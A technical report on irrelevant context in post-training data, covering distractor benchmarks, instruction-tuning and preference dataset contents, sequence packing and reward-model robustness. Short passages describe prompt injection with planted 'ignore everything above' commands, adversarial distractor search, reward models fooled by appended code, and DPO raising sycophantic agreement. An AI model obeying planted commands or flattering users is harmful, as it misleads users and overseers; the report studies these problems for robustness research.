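# Irrelevant Context in Fine-Tuning and RLHF Data, and the Brittleness of Models Trained Without It

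## Irrelevant context and the stages of post-training

Developers turn a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, into an assistant through post-training. This is a second, much smaller round of learning from example responses, judgements about which of two responses is better, and automatic checks of answers. Judging from public information, most prompts in this round contain little irrelevant text. In use, the model reads search results, tool outputs, old conversation and pasted documents, much of it irrelevant to the task. Researchers have measured the effects of irrelevant text on models fairly well, but it is harder to say how much of the harm comes from training on prompts that contain so little of it, partly because most developers do not publish their training data.

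*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much adding an irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem reduces a model's accuracy. It used a test set called GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context). In a simple example from the set, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will turn 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds, just before the question, that Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer.

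The researchers started from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and kept 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They added one sentence from a template to each problem. The templates varied in whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with the characters (Jeanne's neighbour, for example, rather than an unknown Ada), and whether its number was roughly the same size as the numbers in the problem. The researchers checked by hand that no addition changed the solution. The combinations produced 58,052 problems, of which they tested a sample of 4,000.

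The models were code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family, so the results are dated. With a prompt that showed one example solved step by step, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. With a prompt that asked for the solution as a Python program, accuracy fell from 83% to 54.4%. Often the model used the irrelevant number in its calculation. In one problem, Maria buys an 8-dollar bar of soap every two months, and the model has to work out what she will spend on soap in a year. The answer is 48 dollars, but when the problem included a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model answered 960 with one of the prompts.

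Shi and colleagues also counted the problems that the model solved in every variant, which came to 6 out of 100 with the step-by-step prompt. This is a strict measure, because the sample held about 40 variants of each problem and one error was enough to fail it. The 100 problems were also selected for being solvable in their original wording, so some of the drop might well appear under any rewording. But rewording alone would not explain why accuracy with the step-by-step prompt was 80.7% with off-topic additions and only 63.1% with additions on the topic of the problem.

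The result most relevant to training came from adding an irrelevant fact to the worked example in the prompt. The original example is about Elsa and Anna counting their apples, and the modified version adds that Liz has four peaches, which the solution does not use. This raised accuracy on GSM-IC from 72.4% to 76.8% for the step-by-step prompt and from 54.4% to 62.2% for the program prompt, while accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems changed by about two points or less in either direction. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information worked about as well (77.8% for the step-by-step prompt). None of this changed the model's weights, so it is not evidence about post-training. It does suggest that the model already had at least part of the ability to ignore irrelevant information, and that the examples a model has seen affect whether it uses that ability.

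### What counts as irrelevant

Take an input, delete a passage from it, and ask whether the correct response is now different. If it is not, the passage was irrelevant context. A distractor is a piece of irrelevant context, whether it got into the input by accident or somebody put it there on purpose. In symbols, let $y^*(q,c)$ be the correct response to question $q$ when the passage $c$ stands beside it. Then $c$ is a distractor for $q$ if

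$$y^*(q,c) = y^*(q).$$

The test depends only on the correct response, not on what any particular model does. Ideally, the model $f$ would satisfy the matching invariance, $f(q,c) = f(q)$. Because models sample their answers and the wording varies between attempts, researchers usually require only that the probability of a correct answer be the same with and without $c$. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) states the expectation in roughly this form. A model can meet this requirement without being accurate, since it may be wrong equally often with and without $c$, and a model that does better after reading a page of nonsense violates it.

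The deletion test alone wrongly counts context as irrelevant when it contains the answer. Abraham Lincoln's birth date is the same whether or not an encyclopedia article about him is in the prompt, so the article passes the test, even though a model that hasn't memorized the date would need it. Builders of test sets therefore add a second condition, that the context must not contain or imply the answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) wrote misleading additions for a benchmark named NoisyBench and discarded any that changed the correct answer and any that contained or implied it. The two checks removed 2.7% of their samples.

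### Kinds of distractor

A random distractor is text added to the input without regard to the question. For NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues used unrelated documents from a question-answering collection and chat histories from WildChat, a corpus of real conversations with chatbots. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used strings of invented words made from random letters, so that the added text would have almost no bearing on any question.

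A hard negative resembles the question or the evidence needed to answer it, but does not help. The term comes from research on search systems, where it means an irrelevant passage that a retriever ranks highly. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, distinguish between misleading the retriever and misleading the model that writes the answer, and they measure the second directly. They give a model a question and one irrelevant passage, tell it to abstain if the passage does not contain the answer, and measure the probability that it fails to abstain. One of their passages for the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born gives the 1843 birth date of his son, Robert Todd Lincoln, so it has the right surname and a date in the right century. On this measure distraction is a matter of degree, and hard negatives vary widely in how distracting they are.

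Adversarial distractors are found by searching for text that makes a model fail. In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one model write additions to multiple-choice questions, each meant to pull towards a particular wrong option, and tested them on a second model. They then extended the additions that had lowered the second model's success rate most, and counted an addition as successful when that model missed the right answer on every sampled attempt. A classifier rejected additions that changed the question's meaning, and a length cap kept the effect of long inputs out of the results. Performance fell by about 45% on average across four datasets. This drop shows how much harm a deliberate search can do, but it is little help in estimating how often ordinary users would encounter such failures.

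The remaining kind, instruction-like residue, is harmless text that reads like a command but wasn't addressed to the model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built around such text. In one example, the user asks for the names, places and times in an incident report. The report is followed by comments in which one person asks for lines of at most fifteen characters for a phone display, another reminds whoever writes the Python scripts to follow the style guide, and a manager asks for a numbered list for a slide. A correct response extracts the names, places and times without acting on the comments.

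Whether the comments count as irrelevant under the deletion test depends on the task. Deleting them doesn't change the correct list of entities, so for extraction they are distractors. If the task were to translate the whole document, a correct translation would include the comments, and only their force as commands would be irrelevant. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies a more extreme case, in which everything the model has to process looks like an instruction. For example, a user asks for a maths problem to be translated into Chinese, and the model solves it instead. The problem is not irrelevant context under the deletion test, because deleting it would leave nothing to translate. The error looks much the same, but evidence from such cases applies to distractors only by analogy.

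All of these differ from prompt injection, in which somebody plants a command in a document or web page in the hope that a model will carry it out. Random documents, hard negatives and adversarial distractors contain no commands, though an adversary writes the last of these to cause a wrong answer. Residue does contain commands, but they were meant for colleagues. The difference matters for remedies, because a rule that ranks the user's instructions above anything in a retrieved document can help against a planted command, and perhaps against a stray comment about line length, but not against an irrelevant fact such as the birthday of Lincoln's son. In practice the two problems can overlap. The traps in DistractionIF include a few of the injection type, such as commands to ignore everything above them or false claims to the highest priority, so a model's score there reflects both problems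 to some extent.

### What a training example looks like

Post-training usually has several stages, which developers combine in different ways. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release intermediate checkpoints, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. The Jessica problem can serve as the prompt at each stage.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) a training example is a prompt together with a response that a person or another model has written, here the problem and a short solution ending in 24. Training raises the probability of that response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it minimises

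$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability. Instruction tuning is SFT on many different kinds of instruction.

Each example in preference learning has a prompt and two responses, such as a clear solution that reaches 24 and a muddled one that reaches 26, and a person or another model marks the better one. A reward model is a network trained on these pairs to give any response a numerical score. The usual method models the probability that response $a$ is preferred to response $b$ as $\sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a number between 0 and 1. Training fits $r$ to the recorded choices.

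In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Each training example in this step is only a prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same marked pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model for comparison.

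In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training example is a prompt plus something to check the answer against, which for the Jessica problem is 24. The model makes several attempts, a checker gives 1 to those that end in 24 and 0 to the others, and training favours whatever led to a 1. If the reward depends only on the final answer (an outcome reward), an attempt that uses the age of Claire's father and still arrives at 24 gets the same reward as one that ignores it. GRPO, a common algorithm for this stage, scores each attempt relative to the others on the same prompt.

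Every one of these stages uses prompts as input, so a distractor would have to go in the prompt. Under the deletion test, a distractor does not change the correct response, so the written solution, or the number 24, is still right after the distractor is added, and nobody has to label the example again. Marked pairs are a little less safe to reuse, since a response that never mentions the father may look better or worse once he is in the prompt. Distractor training, which is post-training on prompts with added distractors and unchanged targets, relies on being able to reuse labels this way.

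### Measuring instability

Average accuracy can hide most of what a distractor does. Suppose a model answers four questions many times over, with and without irrelevant context, and the context changes the share of correct answers by +0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0. Mean accuracy is unchanged, but the model has become much less reliable on one question and has improved on another, even though the context was irrelevant to both. Zhang and colleagues introduced two measures for such changes after finding that even some 2026 models with nearly constant overall accuracy changed their answers on particular questions.

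Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly without added context, and $s_{ij}$ the same probability with context $j$, out of $M$ contexts. The change for question $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}.$$

Instability (INS) is the average of $|\Delta_i|$ over all questions. In the example it is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.2. Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the worst-affected questions, which Zhang and colleagues define as the worst tenth. The example has only four questions, so it uses the worst quarter, where the loss is 0.4.

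Both measures come out above zero even if context has no effect, because one ignores the sign of chance differences and the other selects the largest losses. Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question without context and 20 with it (two for each of ten contexts). A question that the model gets right half the time would show an average gap of about 0.13 between two such batches by chance alone. To correct for this, they draw both batches at random from the answers without context, compute INS and WTD on these sham comparisons, and subtract the averages from the observed values.

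The corrected numbers can still overstate robustness. A model that rarely answers correctly can have a low WTD without being robust, because it has few correct answers to lose. $\Delta_i$ averages over contexts before INS takes the absolute value, so a question counts as perfectly stable if half of the contexts help and the other half hurt by the same amount.

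## What instruction-tuning data contain

Many prompts in public SFT datasets include a passage, a table or an earlier conversation, and much of that text is often irrelevant to the response. Developers rarely put it there to make the task harder. Distractors that they add or keep on purpose appear mainly in long-document and search subsets, and adversarial distractors almost never appear in descriptions of SFT data. None of the developers discussed below reports what share of its prompt text would pass the deletion test, so the frequencies given here are judgements based on developers' descriptions of their datasets and on individual records.

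### Early open datasets

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve public datasets from the first wave of open chat models. The table gives the paper's averages for seven of them. The paper's own table has no unit for length, but the lengths are most likely in tokens.

| Dataset | Origin of the prompts | Turns | Prompt length | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
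| Super-NaturalInstructions | Research datasets plus written instructions | 1.0 | 291.1 | 38.7 |
| FLAN V2 | Research datasets plus written instructions | 1.0 | 355.7 | 31.2 |
| Dolly | People writing from scratch | 1.0 | 118.1 | 91.3 |
| Open Assistant 1 | People writing from scratch | 1.6 | 34.8 | 212.5 |
| Alpaca | A GPT-3-family model | 1.0 | 27.8 | 64.6 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 3.1 | 17.6 | 52.8 |
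| ShareGPT | Conversations that users shared | 3.2 | 71.0 | 357.8 |

The two datasets with the longest prompts, FLAN V2 and Super-NaturalInstructions, reuse older research datasets for tasks such as reading comprehension and classification, so their prompts often include a passage. Prompt length only sets an upper limit on irrelevant text, since a long prompt can be mostly relevant, as when it contains an article to summarise. Alpaca's prompts average 28 tokens, which leaves almost no room for anything except the request.

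The first record in Dolly contains a question about when Virgin Australia started operating, a short encyclopedia passage, and a response that gives the date as 31 August 2000. The passage also covers the airline's fleet size, the number of cities it serves, and the collapse of a rival airline in September 2001. Those sentences are distractors under the deletion test, and the one about the rival includes a second date. The instruction in Alpaca's first record is a request for three tips for staying healthy, with no added context to delete.

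Answering a question rarely needs the whole passage, so incidental irrelevant text is probably common in datasets that include reading comprehension. It is a mild distraction, though. The Virgin Australia passage, for example, is a few sentences long and states the answer in plain words.

Earlier turns of a ShareGPT conversation can also be irrelevant text. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and then for a birthday poem, the spreadsheet discussion is irrelevant to the poem, whereas a second message such as "make it shorter" can't be understood without the earlier turn. Wang and colleagues trained their models to predict each response from the whole conversation up to that point, so any change of subject put incidental distractors into the training input. They did not count these changes. They also split long conversations into blocks of at most 2,048 tokens, which can cut a response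 off from earlier text that it needs.

The choice of dataset affected how well models answered from a supplied passage. Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each dataset and tested it on TyDiQA, a multilingual test in which the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. The score rose from 43.2 to 50.2 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions and to 47.2 after FLAN V2, but fell to 31.1 after Alpaca and 30.5 after ShareGPT. This fits the idea that models learn to use passages by training on prompts that contain them. However, the score also penalises extra words, and ShareGPT's responses are more than ten times as long as FLAN's, so longer answers probably explain some of the fall.

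### Datasets with retrieved passages

Researchers building systems that answer from search results have often treated their training data as a separate category from general instruction data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, assembled about 257,000 instruction examples from Dolly, ShareGPT and similar sources, and removed those that came with context, such as Dolly's summarisation tasks. They put tasks with context in a second group, which included news articles to summarise and questions from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, two question-answering collections, with up to five retrieved passages per question. At least one passage had to mention the answer. The others could be irrelevant, and many would be hard negatives because a search system had ranked them highly.

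Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B first on the tasks with context and then on the instruction data. The second round made the model much better at following instructions, but its faithfulness score on summarisation and free-form questions fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The score dropped for both short and long answers, so length alone doesn't explain it. The result is only weak evidence about how models handle distractors, because an answer counts as faithful if the supplied text supports it. A model that copied a wrong answer from an irrelevant passage could still score well.

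Even data designed for retrieval can leave out most distractors. *xRAG* (2024), a method that compresses a retrieved document into a single token, uses about a million training examples of reading comprehension, summarisation and question answering. It uses tasks chosen because the answer depends closely on the context, and where documents are retrieved for training, it includes only the top-ranked one. A model trained this way gets little practice at picking out a useful document from several irrelevant ones.

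In *Retrieval Meets Long Context Large Language Models*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 102,000 samples from FLAN, Dolly, Open Assistant and other sources, using a template that put any context before the dialogue. In testing, the models received five to twenty retrieved chunks of up to 300 words each. Five chunks averaged more than 2,000 tokens on every test set, several times the length of the average prompt in FLAN V2, Dolly or Open Assistant. Retrieval still raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a short context window from 31.6 to 36.0 when the model received the top five chunks instead of a truncated document. So a model can benefit from partly irrelevant retrieved text even when much of its SFT data consists of short prompts, although this comparison does not measure how much the irrelevant chunks lowered its score.

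### Current mixtures

The Allen Institute for AI released the open model family Tulu 3 in 2024. Its public SFT mixture has about 939,000 prompts, including data from FLAN, Open Assistant and WildChat. More than a quarter are synthetic maths, coding and instruction-following prompts that a model wrote for invented personas. Smaller subsets contain tables and passages from scientific papers, which probably hold most of the incidental irrelevant text outside FLAN and the conversations. The mixture also has adversarially written safety prompts, but these try to obtain a harmful response rather than distract the model from another question.

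For the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, the same institute started from 100,000 examples based on an earlier mixture. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports adding new prompts for science and instruction following, more WildChat conversations, and function-calling data, in which the model requests an external tool and reads the result. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses this SFT data and mentions that the prompts include web-search questions. Tool results and web pages are likely to contain a lot that the answer doesn't need. The records are public, so someone could count how much.

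NVIDIA has described the SFT data for its Nemotron models in more detail. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it recorded other models answering questions with search tools and used the recordings as training examples. About 21,700 of them come from OpenResearcher, a public collection in which a model searches an index of 15 million web documents, opens pages and looks for evidence in them. NVIDIA also worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 searches. Most pages opened during those searches will contribute nothing to the answer, so the data contains distractors from the search engine without anyone having to add them.

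The deletion test is harder to apply in a long search. A useless page may have no effect on the final answer, but it can lead the model to try a different query next, which makes it relevant to that step. NVIDIA also trained a specialised search model on examples in which the software discards earlier search results once the history grows too long. This teaches the model to work with less old text but doesn't give it practice at ignoring old text that is still there.

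For Ultra's synthetic conversations, NVIDIA took opening prompts from real chats and had a model play the user in later turns, with strategies such as asking for clarification, challenging an assumption or applying the answer to a new case. All the strategies NVIDIA names keep the earlier turns relevant, and none is an abrupt change of subject. Some conversations do contain another kind of deliberate noise, because NVIDIA left weaker responses in the earlier assistant turns and trained the model only on the final, good response. These flawed turns resemble distractors because the model must avoid being misled by them. But many would fail the deletion test because the user's next message refers back to them.

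Long-document data come closest to distractor training. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA grouped books, papers, financial reports and code repositories by topic and joined related documents into inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. A model then wrote questions that take at least four to seven steps and draw on scattered passages. Nearly all of an input this long could probably be deleted without affecting the answer. Because the documents share a topic, some of the unneeded text will resemble the needed evidence, as hard negatives do. NVIDIA describes its aim as multi-document reasoning rather than robustness to distractors, but the trained model still has to find the relevant passages.

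Long-context examples are a small share of the mixture by number of records, but a larger share by volume of input. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a related NVIDIA release, has 234,000 long-context SFT samples and more than ten million chat samples. The larger of its two long-context sets has 160,000 samples averaging 128,000 tokens, or about 20 billion tokens in total.

Neither count indicates how much the model learns from these examples, because SFT trains it only on the tokens of the response. Number the conversations in a batch from 1 to $K$, and let $n_k$ be the number of response tokens in conversation $k$ and $L_k$ the sum of the losses on them. In its first stage of SFT for Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA averaged over all response tokens in the batch:

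$$\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_K}{n_1 + \dots + n_K}.$$

Suppose a batch has one 50-token answer about a long report and one 10,000-token maths solution. The answer about the report then accounts for 0.5% of the average. NVIDIA found that a single stage of SFT made the model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs, so it added a second stage that gives each conversation equal weight:

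$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{L_1}{n_1} + \dots + \frac{L_K}{n_K}\right).$$

Under this rule the short answer accounts for half. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, the change restored performance on such tasks. NVIDIA did not test distractors separately, but finding one fact in a long document is a task of this type. A model could therefore be trained on many noisy prompts and still learn little from them if the responses are short and the loss is averaged over tokens.

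The most recent release, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), has more long-input data. It reuses Ultra's long-context examples and adds synthetic graphs that the model has to trace, questions about documents up to hundreds of pages long, and translations of whole books and reports. Nearly every sentence of the source matters in translation, so a long input does not always contain many distractors. NVIDIA reports that training on recordings of long search and coding tasks can improve performance on other long inputs.

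Ultra's training includes adversarial material, but outside the general SFT stage. NVIDIA trained one specialised model to resist commands that an attacker had planted in tool results, and another to choose the right document-extraction tool when the prompt also offered distractor tools. It then used these models to train the main one. The adversarial texts are prompt injections, and no SFT subset that NVIDIA describes for Ultra uses irrelevant facts selected because they made a model fail.

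### How developers remove noise

A person who writes a prompt for a dataset usually has one task in mind and includes only what it needs. Real users may paste a whole email thread to ask about one line, but a contributor inventing a request has no thread to paste. This is probably part of why Open Assistant's prompts are short, although many real requests are short too. Some of Dolly's prompts are exceptions and include passages, because their tasks call for a reference text.

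Synthetic generation has a similar effect. For the financial questions in Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA started from 565 expert-written questions, expanded them across large American companies and several years, and attached the sections of each company's annual or quarterly filings that the original dataset marked as relevant. This leaves out the other sections, but the attached ones still contain irrelevant sentences because a filing section covers far more than one question needs.

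After generating the answers, NVIDIA had a model label each pair answerable or unanswerable and kept only those with a complete answer. The final set has 366,243 pairs. This filter removes cases in which all of the supplied text is irrelevant and the correct response is to say that the answer is missing. A model trained only on the remaining pairs could learn that the supplied filing always contains what it needs.

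Some filters shorten the context for practical reasons. NVIDIA generated about 20,000 requests for command-line coding assistants and removed about a quarter because they referred to existing code that the training environment lacked. It then added roughly 3,000 tasks with real repositories, but told the models to avoid running unit tests, largely to save engineering effort and partly to keep large test outputs out of the recordings. Long logs with one useful line are a typical distractor for a coding assistant, so the recordings contain less irrelevant text than real coding work does.

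Most of the other filters are applied to the response. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA discarded recordings of coding agents that spent most of their turns reading files and rarely edited any. For the long-document questions in Nemotron 3 Super, it generated eight solutions per question, took the majority answer and kept the shortest solution that reached it. Filters like these can also change which prompts remain. If a distractor misleads the model that writes the training responses, a correctness check will tend to discard that example, leaving prompts whose distractors did less harm. Developers have good reason to discard wrong responses, since SFT would teach the model to reproduce them, but they could keep the prompt and write a correct response, which would take more work.

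### Sequence packing

Training examples vary greatly in length, and padding the short ones wastes computation, so developers often join many examples into one long sequence, a technique called sequence packing. Nemotron 3.5 Super's SFT used sequences of up to 524,288 tokens, and NVIDIA's figures imply that each held about 91 records on average. For Ultra, NVIDIA kept conversations whole, placed each one in the partly filled sequence where it left the least room, and prevented identical prompts from sharing a sequence.

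Packing can expose a model to a large amount of irrelevant text. In a language model with ordinary causal attention, each token can draw on every earlier token in the sequence, so the Virgin Australia question might follow dozens of conversations about unrelated things. A stricter attention mask prevents this. If $d(i)$ is the conversation that contains token $i$, the mask lets token $i$ draw on token $j$ only when

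$$j \le i \quad\text{and}\quad d(j) = d(i).$$

An attention mask can keep conversations packed into the same training sequence from influencing one another. A mask alone would not be enough for the Nemotron models, because they also have Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running state. The training software would also have to reset that state at every boundary between conversations. NVIDIA's account of packing for Ultra does not mention masks or resets, so it is unclear whether its conversations could influence one another.

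Even without such a mask, a model learns something different from packed conversations than from a distractor inside a prompt. Special tokens mark where one conversation ends and the next begins, so the model can simply learn to disregard everything before the last boundary. But no marker separates the sentence about the rival airline from the sentence with the founding date, so the model has to read both and decide which one answers the question. Packed conversations are also paired without regard to content, so at best they offer practice with random distractors. That practice might help with an unrelated document in a prompt, but there is less reason to expect it to help with hard negatives.

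NVIDIA's long-document examples also join separate texts, but within a single prompt, followed by a question about them. The model needs access to all of the documents to answer, so a mask between them would make the task impossible.

### What closed developers disclose

In 2022, OpenAI described in some detail the SFT data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which included about 13,000 prompts from contractors and customers. The documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish with current models usually name only broad sources of training data, such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic data. They normally omit the size of the SFT mixture, sample prompts and filtering rules.

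Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies add distractors to their SFT data, even by observing how a model behaves. A model that ignores irrelevant text may have practised on noisy prompts, or it may owe the ability to pretraining, reinforcement learning or scale, and a model that fails may have seen the wrong kind of distractors. Open datasets built with closed models don't reveal this either. The developers of Olmo 3 replaced responses from older OpenAI models with responses from GPT-4.1, which may pass on some of GPT-4.1's habits but don't show what its training prompts contained.

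## What preference data and reinforcement-learning tasks contain

Judging from published datasets, the prompts used for preference learning and RLVR contain about as little irrelevant text as SFT prompts, partly because developers reuse many of the same ones. The main exception is reinforcement learning with tools, where search results and program logs contain plenty of text the model doesn't need. A distractor in the prompt is less useful in preference learning than in SFT. An SFT example with a distractor in the prompt and a correct response trains the model to give that response despite the distractor, but a preference pair does something similar only if the distractor caused an error in the rejected response and not in the chosen one.

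### Where the pairs come from

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, was one of the first large public preference datasets. For the helpfulness data, contractors chatted with a model about whatever they liked, saw two responses at each turn and picked the better one. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies. The prompt in each pair is the conversation so far, so most of the irrelevant text in the prompts probably comes from changes of subject.

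UltraFeedback, released in 2023, contains about 64,000 prompts from existing collections such as FLAN and ShareGPT. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated the answers rather than human annotators. The Allen Institute for AI used a similar procedure for its Tulu 3 models, reusing many of their SFT prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024) includes the templates that the judging model filled in, some of which cover a single aspect of quality, such as honesty.

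For the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, the institute drew most of its DPO prompts from the SFT mixture and added some from UltraFeedback and one other set. The table lists the sources most likely to contain irrelevant text, with counts from *Olmo 3*.

| Source | SFT prompts | DPO prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 89,981 | 16,120 |
| SciRiff (passages from scientific papers) | 4,557 | 8,874 |
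| TableGPT (tables) | 5,000 | 1,218 |
| Tool use | 227,579 | none |
| Chats with invented earlier questions | none | 5,000 |
| Whole dataset | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |

FLAN, SciRiff and TableGPT together supply about a tenth of the DPO prompts, compared with 5% of the SFT prompts. However, the DPO set has no tool-use examples, which make up more than a tenth of the SFT data and probably contain much of its irrelevant text.

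The 5,000 chats in the table are the part of the DPO set closest to distractor training. The developers built each chat by inventing earlier user turns for a prompt and adding answers to them. These turns were either paraphrases of the prompt or related questions that could stand alone. A related but independent question is often irrelevant to the final one, yet similar enough to count as a hard negative. The developers wanted to make the model better at long conversations, and they don't report whether the earlier turns misled any of the responses.

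NVIDIA has used reward models to train its recent models on preferences. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it ran RLHF as a separate stage after reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, it combined the two and sent each response to a checker or a reward model, depending on the task. Here the model being trained writes the responses, so a distractor can matter only if it misleads that model and the reward model scores the misled response lower.

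### What a pair teaches

Suppose a shopper writes that she is buying three lamps at 20 dollars each, that delivery costs 5 dollars, and that her sister paid 12 dollars for delivery last month. She asks how much she owes. The sister's delivery charge is a distractor. In the preference pair, the chosen response adds 60 and 5 to get the correct answer, 65 dollars, while the rejected one adds 60 and 12 to get 72. The responses differ in which delivery charge they use, so training on this pair pushes the model away from using the distractor.

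The rejected response could instead miscalculate three times 20 as 50 and answer 55. The prompt would still contain the distractor, but the pair would train the model on multiplication. If the rejected response rambles but still reaches 65, the pair trains the model on length. If a careless rater marks 72 as the better answer, training pushes the model towards using the distractor.

The same thing can be seen in the loss function. Let $x$ be the whole prompt, including the distractor, and let $y^+$ and $y^-$ be the chosen and rejected responses. DPO minimises

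$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy of the model and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far training moves away from it. The distractor is part of $x$ in all four probabilities, so only the difference between the responses determines what training favours. A reward model works in a similar way. If its score is the sum of a part $g(x)$ that depends only on the prompt and a part $h(x,y)$ that also depends on the response, then

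$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-),$$

and $g(x)$ cancels out. A reward model can therefore learn from a noisy prompt only through the way the two responses deal with it. Pairs about multiplication or length may still help a little, since they give the model practice at producing good answers with irrelevant text present, but this is a much weaker signal.

The Olmo 3 experiments show how much the contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters in general. For one DPO set, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen responses and a model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. Fine-tuning a development version of Olmo 3 on the chosen responses alone lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers also tried using stronger models in the older procedure, in which a judge picks among several models'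 answers, but the new pairs brought no gain. They suspect that the responses were all too good to differ in a useful way. Making sure to include weaker models and using the worst response as the rejected one worked much better.

If all the models in a pool ignore the sister's delivery charge, the judge chooses between several responses that reach 65, and the pair will differ in some other way. A very weak model is more likely to be misled, but it also makes many other mistakes, so only some of its rejected responses will meet the condition. Researchers have compared the chosen and rejected responses in two DPO datasets, and this report discusses those results later, with the effects of each training stage.

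Preference pairs can also teach things that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before. Training on pairs from a large and a small model produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs judged by GPT, although both kinds drew on the same pool of prompts. So the prompts in a preference set are a poor guide to what it teaches, and this probably applies to distractors as well.

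### Whether raters and reward models notice

No published study appears to test whether human raters catch errors caused by distractors. A rater who works out the lamp order will reject 72, but one who doesn't may accept it, because the wrong answer is as fluent as the right one and uses a number from the prompt. To check an answer about a long document, a rater would have to find the right passage and rule out the others, and may not have time.

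There is more evidence on reward models, although it comes from older models and slightly different tests. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to rank a good response above a bad one. They altered the examples in 28 ways that should not change the ranking, then tested ten reward models with high scores on RewardBench. Seven of these give each response a score, and three are language models that read both responses and name the better one.

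Several of the alterations add text. The table gives the loss in ranking accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the results for individual models. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Added text | Median loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Empty phrases such as "and true is true", after the prompt and both responses | 2.5 | −13 to 7 |
| The good response, before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 13.5 | 3 to 43 |
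| The good response, after the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 10 | −1 to 29 |
| The comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 3 | −22 to 20 |
| The comment "bad" on every line of the good program and "good" on every line of the bad one | 60 | 35 to 86 |
| The other response's program, after the end of each program | 48.5 | 17 to 78 |

Empty phrases had little effect on most models. The one that gained 13 points had started with the lowest accuracy.

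The results for text that the model should ignore are harder to interpret. The added text contains a good answer, so it doesn't meet the second condition for irrelevant context. Someone who sees an answer followed by an instruction to ignore it might also conclude that the user wants a different one. Some of the loss could therefore come from interpreting an unusual prompt in this reasonable way.

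The programming results are clearer. The appended program never runs because the function has already returned, so the good response still works and the bad one still fails. Yet the accuracy of seven of the ten reward models fell below 50%, which is worse than random guessing, and one dropped from 93% to 15%. They seem to have weighted correct-looking code heavily wherever it appeared. In RLHF, this could reward a model for adding useless material to a wrong answer. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness with format. Reward models often gave lower scores to reformatted answers that produced safer models when used for training.

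None of these tests includes a response with an error caused by a distractor in the prompt, so they don't measure how often a reward model would prefer 72 to 65. They do show that irrelevant text can change a reward model's ranking, which is reason to doubt that it would reliably catch such errors. Wu and colleagues reduced the losses by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Later work, covered in a later section, designed preference pairs and rewards specifically for robustness to distractors.

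### Tasks with checkable answers

A checker compares the model's answer with the correct answer, 65, and gives 72 a reward of 0, so it can penalize an error caused by a distractor without identifying the cause. Distractors would therefore fit naturally into RLVR, but most of its standard tasks have none.

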